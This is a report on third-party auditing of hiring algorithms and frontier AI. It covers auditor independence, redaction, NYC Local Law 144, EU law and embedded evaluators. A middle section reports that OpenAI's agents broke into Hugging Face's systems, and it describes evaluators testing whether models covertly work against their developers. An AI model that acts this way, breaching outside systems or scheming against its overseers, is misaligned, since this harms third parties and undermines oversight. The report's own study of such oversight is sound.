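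Two examples come from hiring. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consulting firm ORCAA. The auditors reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently test HireVue's data or models. HireVue also handled the public communication of the results and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading them. Pymetrics, another hiring company, helped frame the questions for what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". In both cases, the auditors may have been right about everything they examined, but the company influenced what they examined.

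| Term | How it can shape the finding | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The employer hires the firm whose fairness measure it expects to pass | A regulator or accreditation body assigns the auditor |
| Payment | The auditor fears losing next year's contract | A common fund pays a fixed fee |
| Scope | The fault lies in a part that the auditor may not examine | The auditor may follow a lead outside the original scope |
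| Editing | The employer removes the figures for group B as confidential | Both sides fix the grounds for redaction in advance, and the report marks every redaction |
| Publication | The employer commissions three audits and publishes the best one | The auditor registers each audit before it begins |

The choice of auditor can matter even if every auditor is honest. Suppose auditors measure fairness in different ways, and each has a 20% chance of passing the same faulty system. If their opinions are independent, an employer that asks five of them for a preliminary opinion has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one that would pass the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favorable opinion in this way. It also proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

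### Evidence on choice and payment

Raji and colleagues cite studies from several industries in which auditors were more lenient when they had something to gain. Car owners who could choose their inspectors picked lenient ones. Emissions-testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

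The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, followed 473 plants for two years. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

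1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

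These effects are large, and random assignment makes them convincing. However, the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, all at once, so nobody can tell from the main results how much the change in payment contributed. Raji and colleagues' summary of the experiment as evidence about who pays the auditor is therefore a little too simple. An AI regulator that set up a central fund but never rechecked the audits might get a much smaller improvement.

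Rechecking should be feasible for many AI audits. If the employer keeps the audited snapshot, a second auditor could rerun a random tenth of the tests and compare the results. Findings that rest on interviews and judgement would be harder to recheck.

In established audit systems, the auditee often selects and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues classify six of ten third-party schemes this way, including those for children's products and financial statements. All six require auditors to have accreditation, which they can lose. The energy company Enron paid the same firm for audits and consulting, and after Enron collapsed, the US also created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Raji and colleagues recommend a similar board for AI auditors, with the power to discipline them and to ban them from selling other services to auditees.

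The evidence for making companies change auditors regularly is weaker. Auditors become more lenient with companies they know well, but they also need time to learn how a company works. A new auditor could easily miss a fault like the one in the hiring system's form-conversion program.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Even an auditor with no ties to the employer has to take some things on trust, such as the authenticity of the exported log. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit provides. They differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on what the company says.

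| Level | Reliance on the company's honesty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | High: the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Lower: the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
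| AAL-3 | Lower still: the auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |
| AAL-4 | Lowest: the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |

The levels are meant for leading AI companies, but the idea also applies to the hiring system. An auditor who calculates selection rates from a log that the employer exported is working at roughly the first level. One who draws the sample, checks it against the mail provider's records and interviews recruiters is closer to the second. Ruling out deception would require evidence that the employer has no other servers and no second log, and current methods fall short of providing it.

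A high level of access would not make up for a lack of independence, because an auditor could see everything in a company and still be afraid to report what they found. *Frontier AI Auditing* rightly treats independence as a separate requirement.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems represented METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, sets out what the agreement with OpenAI covered. The investigators could examine how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. Everything else was out of scope, including:

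- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate

Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. OpenAI has since said that related activity began in May and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI also wrote its own report, based partly on the investigation. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and it was not their job to check its claims, so their work does not confirm it.

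The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models that helped them read the records, which METR put at about $400,000. One of these models was a version of GPT-5.6 that had played a small part in the incident, so the investigators relied partly on OpenAI's own product to examine the company.

OpenAI cooperated in other ways. It provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, arranged conversations with staff, and invited the investigators back twice when the data from their first visit was insufficient. Greenblatt calls this an excellent precedent for investigating such incidents.

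Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some also said the report was not independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and could refuse to invite the same people next time. They contrasted the team with the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which does not need an airline's goodwill.

The published findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, so the terms of access evidently did not stop the investigators from reporting bad news within the agreed scope. But the terms come close to one of Raji and colleagues' conditions, since the investigators had to agree the scope with OpenAI and could use only the access it granted. The report is good evidence about one week of the agents' behaviour, but it provides almost no assurance about OpenAI's safeguards, which many readers probably cared about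 more.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 several AI companies called for outside assessors to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. They also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to a finished model is not enough. Outsiders have usually tested models shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but the argument is sound. An auditor of the hiring system would also struggle to learn about recruiters' workload from outside.

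More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators must be independent and open about their methods and terms, and they need the same access as highly privileged employees. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise and must not retaliate against evaluators.

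A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives a team from METR "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that the team has six people, with company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes much narrower terms.

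| Term | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | METR relies on donations but accepts free use of companies' models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
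| Redaction | Time-limited, and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Openness about limits | Evaluators disclose their access and terms | METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified | Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused |

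Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In return, Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

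### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Transluce and three other assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of several of their agreements with OpenAI.

| Assessor | Task | Terms that matter for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
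| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | It sets its own priorities, but only for that run |
| Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Public results only for released models |

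Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it makes interviews much less useful as evidence.

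Goodfire's work resembles consulting more than auditing. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. An evaluation done mainly for the auditee's own researchers would count as a first-party audit under ISO's definition.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but still welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to admit credible evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access.

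### What redaction does to a published finding

Companies have reasons for keeping some evidence private. Anthropic says that some of its evidence could help malicious actors and that other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the evidence and have them publish their reasoning and conclusions.

The usefulness of a redacted audit report depends on how much of the auditor's reasoning remains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, apparently a broader right than the narrow categories announced in October would allow. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove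 confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than undisclosed redaction, because readers know where the gaps are. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check whether METR chose the right one, so they have to rely on its judgement.

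A company can also influence a report by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit. Raji and colleagues mention a similar rule for US financial auditors, whose oversight board does not publish certain deficiencies if the firm corrects them within 12 months. Such a grace period encourages repairs, but in the hiring example, an employer that fixed its eligibility rule in time could keep the fault out of the report, and the applicants it had wrongly rejected would never find out. The auditor should therefore report corrected faults too, once the danger has passed.

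### Money and closeness

METR's policy of refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but not every evaluator can rely on donations. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture also announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025. The partnership seems to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate.

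Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a donor whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR. Gyges further objects that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

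Gyges's article is openly hostile and goes beyond this evidence, for instance by attributing bad intentions to both organisations. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot resolve. Its statement about the redactions also suggests that it was not only trying to please Anthropic. Still, disclosure does not remove a conflict, and the objection about revocable access seems right. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but those banks cannot remove the examiners.

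The reforms in Gujarat suggest a remedy. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators at random and have other evaluators recheck a sample of their work. Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organisations have the necessary skills, and the most experienced ones already have ties to the companies. It would be easier for hiring systems, which far more auditors can examine.

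### Auditing without permission

An auditor who doesn't need the auditee's permission avoids most of these conflicts, because the auditee can't choose the questions or edit the report. Raji and colleagues credit outsiders such as journalists and academics with some of the most important discoveries of bias in AI, although such work is not usually called an audit. But these outsiders can see much less of the system and risk legal trouble.

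Raji and colleagues describe several cases of companies using legal threats or legal action against outside scrutiny. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to the advertising researchers whose accounts it later disabled. Instagram threatened legal action against the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. Companies have also used anti-hacking laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to block studies that automatically collect data from websites.

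An outside auditor could test an employer's hiring system by submitting invented applications through its website, but the website's terms may forbid false information. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to look for discrimination and feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal court decided in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service would not in itself be a crime under the Act. The decision doesn't bind most other courts, and an employer could still sue for breach of contract or block the auditor's accounts.

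A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people from penalties if they follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies offer two kinds. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. Researchers need both, since a company that has promised not to sue can still stop a study by closing the researcher's account.

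*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, and victims of careless auditing should still be able to claim compensation. Raji and colleagues suggest enforcing such conditions through accreditation, which auditors could lose for selling information to competitors or failing to protect personal data. They want accreditation to be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. A safe harbour limited to university researchers would not protect a newsroom like ProPublica.

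For the hiring system, the auditor might reasonably be required to limit the number of invented applications, withdraw them before they take a real candidate's interview slot, keep real applicants' data out of the study, and tell the employer about any security hole before publishing it. The employer should not be able to demand advance approval of the tests or the report, because the outside auditor would then have the same restrictions as an invited one and far less access.

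## What required audits have found and changed

Employers can usually refuse an audit, but a few laws now require one. New York City has the longest record of required audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly audit of certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city was the first jurisdiction to mandate bias audits for commercial algorithms.

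### What New York's law reaches

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which are tools that use machine learning or a similar statistical technique and either replace a human decision or substantially assist it. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

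The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) sets out what the audit must contain. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and doesn't have to look at age, disability or pregnancy.

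The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have helped build the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. But the city doesn't approve auditors, so the company under audit can choose its own.

If groups A and B differ in race or sex, the law would reach the hiring example roughly as follows.

| Component | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model and threshold | Yes | They reject everyone below 0.6 on the score alone |
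| Eligibility rule | Probably not | People wrote the rule, and it makes no statistical prediction |
| Stored applications | No | The auditor counts results and doesn't have to examine the training data |
| Text filter | Probably not | It hides passages but doesn't assess the applicant |
| Recruiter and screen | Only the recommendation, if it outweighs every other factor | The law covers tools, not human judgement |
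| Event log | No | The law sets no standard for logs |
| Bought-in agent | Probably not | It writes to people whom the recruiter has already chosen |

An audit under this law could therefore miss the worst fault in the example. With the original eligibility rule, the employer would publish an impact ratio of 1 for the model, although the ratio for the whole system is 0.625.

The prescribed measure can also mislead. For tools that produce scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 520 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 480 of 1,000 from group B score above it, for a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the highest scorers, 150 from group A and 90 from group B, the ratio of interview rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is 0.6.

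The law would not cover the same model, and the employer would need no audit, if recruiters read every application and gave the model's score no more weight than work experience. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties.

Local Law 144 also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result or stop using the tool. A low ratio could still lead to a lawsuit under other laws against discrimination.

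### How few employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for Wright and colleagues, spending up to 30 minutes on each. In the final count, 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for instance, warehouse work.

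The roughly 95% of these employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. They may not use such software, or may have decided that their software falls outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

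Some employers probably had bad results and kept them private. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial incentive to do this, because a single violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, and the researchers got no answer when they asked why.

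### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit under the law up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but they published their data and code so others can check the analysis.

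At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding of only 9 such ratios among 386, because those 386 came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If low ratios occurred at random at that rate, about half of all reports would contain at least one. To interpret the statement that an audit had "a ratio below 0.8", a reader therefore needs to know how many ratios the auditor calculated and how many people were in each group.

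Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. The city forbids auditors to infer it, which avoids the errors that inferred labels bring but leaves the gaps open. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gaps could matter. If x applicants did not state their group, and all of them might belong to the group in question, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

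passed / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (passed + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose the hiring model passes 50% of group A and 180 of 400 known applicants from group B, or 45%, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their group. If all 100 belonged to B and the model rejected them, B's selection rate would be 180/500, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If all 100 belonged to B and the model passed them, the rate would be 280/500, or 56%, and the ratio would be 1.12.

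By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants were distributed among the groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even then, a published ratio of 0.85 offers little reassurance if many applicants did not state their group.

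Some audits had little to do with how the employer used the tool. The law lets employers pool their data with other users of the same software, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools appeared to include results from the same analyses. Pooling is legal and may explain this, but an applicant reading JetBlue's report would learn little about how the airline itself used the tools.

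About 16% of the reports used test data. The city allows this when an employer has too little data of its own, but it sets no standards for test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another case, the test data produced equal selection rates for every group. Applicants could learn little from either result about how the tool would treat them.

### How the city enforced the law

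The city mostly waits for complaints, and applicants seldom know enough to make one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review that called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

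Even the second count probably misses most violations. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that use such tools without publishing one.

The auditors' test calls exposed a fault that the city could not have found in its own complaint records, because the lost calls never reached those records. In one case, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. An auditor could run similar mystery-shopper tests on the hiring system's appeals process.

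Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints, train its staff and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this argument is weak because the department doesn't look for non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

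Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. Its prediction calls for some caution because the firm, like DCI, sells help with compliance, but the extra money and staff would address the department's earlier complaint that it lacked resources.

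### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more of the hiring example than New York's law, including the data, documentation, logs and human oversight, but it doesn't require a third-party audit of a hiring system. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and Article 43 determines who does the checking.

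| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for employment, education, credit and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, if the provider fully applies the EU's harmonised standards | The provider itself or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if the standards don't exist or the provider doesn't fully apply them | An outside body |
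| AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices | An outside body if the rules for that product require one |

The outside bodies are called notified bodies, and national authorities have to approve them. For a biometric system, the notified body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management, and can test the system and get access to the training data. It may request access to the model itself only after other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient.

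For the hiring system, the employer would check its own documentation, declare that the system complies and attach a CE mark. ISO calls this a first-party audit. A careful employer would still find many faults this way, because it would have to examine parts of the system that Local Law 144 does not cover. But an employer that saw nothing wrong with its eligibility rule beforehand might well not change its mind after the assessment.

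The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and most other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the rules apply, there can be no evidence of whether self-assessment under the Act improves hiring systems.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, relies much more on outside auditors. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its recommendation algorithms create.

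The auditors give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, they must recommend specific measures. The company then has one month to explain in writing how it is carrying them out, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It must also publish the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential information.

Local Law 144 imposes no such duty to respond. If it did, the employer in the hiring example would have to follow its posted impact ratio of 0.7 by naming a remedy, such as a lower threshold, or defending the ratio in public.

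The Digital Services Act also has stricter independence rules. An auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as most of the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

The Act's criteria are also hard to test. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks, and an auditor has to decide what that means for a particular platform before testing it. If the platform supplies the definition, the auditor may only be confirming that the company meets its own standard. New York's law has a precise criterion, but it covers very little.

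### Deadlines and state laws for frontier AI

The leading AI companies have so far accepted outside assessment mostly by choice, as with embedded evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gave no dates for its four commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed in December with the administration's AI task force.

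| Date | What each company has promised to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. The list also doesn't specify what the auditors will examine, how much access they will have or whether they will publish anything. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a consulting firm to review a few documents.

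The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards for their controls. An auditor hired in December may therefore start without agreed criteria. This could be useful if the auditors help expose gaps in the draft standards, but the companies will write the standards themselves.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes 2026 laws in Illinois, California and Virginia. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills.

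- **Illinois:** SB 315 requires developers of frontier AI to get an independent audit every year, with rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results.
- **California:** SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- **Virginia:** HB 797 asks a state commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

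Of these laws, only Illinois's requires a company to undergo an audit. California's registry could keep out incompetent auditors, and the threat of removal could discourage dishonest ones. But the registry's effect depends on how the state interprets "audit". If the term covered any outside test of an AI system, a newsroom or university group might have to register before doing the kind of work that exposed problems in COMPAS.

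Developing standards may take longer than registration. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that designing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still very hard. Requiring annual audits doesn't solve that problem, but it gives more people a reason to work on it.

### Whether companies act on the findings

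The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) provides the best evidence about frontier AI. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, containing 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible safety hazard, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

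The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company announced a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because it would include cases where a company fixed a fault quietly or announced the fix without saying who had found the fault. Companies have reasons to do this, such as avoiding bad publicity. But outsiders can't count repairs they can't see, and users of the model can't tell whether a published fault still exists. The remaining 25 findings are documented cases in which a specific remedy followed an outside evaluation.

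An older case shows more clearly that an audit can change a product. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified faces as male or female. The software misclassified darker-skinned women 21% to 35% of the time and lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time. Later that year, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested the three companies' new versions and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

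The comparison with Amazon and Kairos makes it unlikely that the whole industry was improving at that speed anyway, though it wasn't a randomised experiment and covered only five companies. The auditors had only black-box access and no right to demand anything, but they published a specific number for each named company and later measured it again. Few of the audits under Local Law 144 allow such a comparison over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the year before.

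Local Law 144 has also led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers did the same, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software. Recruiters have biases too, and no law requires employers to publish the recruiters' impact ratios.

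### Whether audits make weak systems look safe

Critics argue that audits can do harm by giving a system an approval it doesn't deserve. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes this case about frontier AI. It argues that evaluators assume a company may continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the company should have to show that the system is safe. It also argues that evaluators can't establish safety, and cites the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive safety assessments.

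The published audits from New York give some support to this worry. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One dashboard marked every result green based only on test data. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Applicants who read these claims could easily trust the tools more than the evidence justifies.

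But the objection is to what the law lets a company do before and after the audit. Without Local Law 144, employers could use the same tools and publish nothing. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider that needs a certificate from a notified body can't sell its system without one. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, as the essay recommends. Requiring certification for every small hiring tool would be expensive, but it seems reasonable for systems that could do serious and irreversible harm.

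Nobody has measured whether audits reduce the pressure for stricter rules, which would be their most serious drawback. The evidence on repairs is better but still limited. It suggests that companies are more likely to fix problems when the auditor names the product, publishes a figure the company can improve, and repeats the test. A duty to respond, as in the Digital Services Act, should also help.

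Even public bodies don't always carry out what auditors recommend. In 2023, the State Comptroller's office made recommendations on New York City's own use of AI. When its auditors later followed up, they found that the city had only partly implemented them (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).
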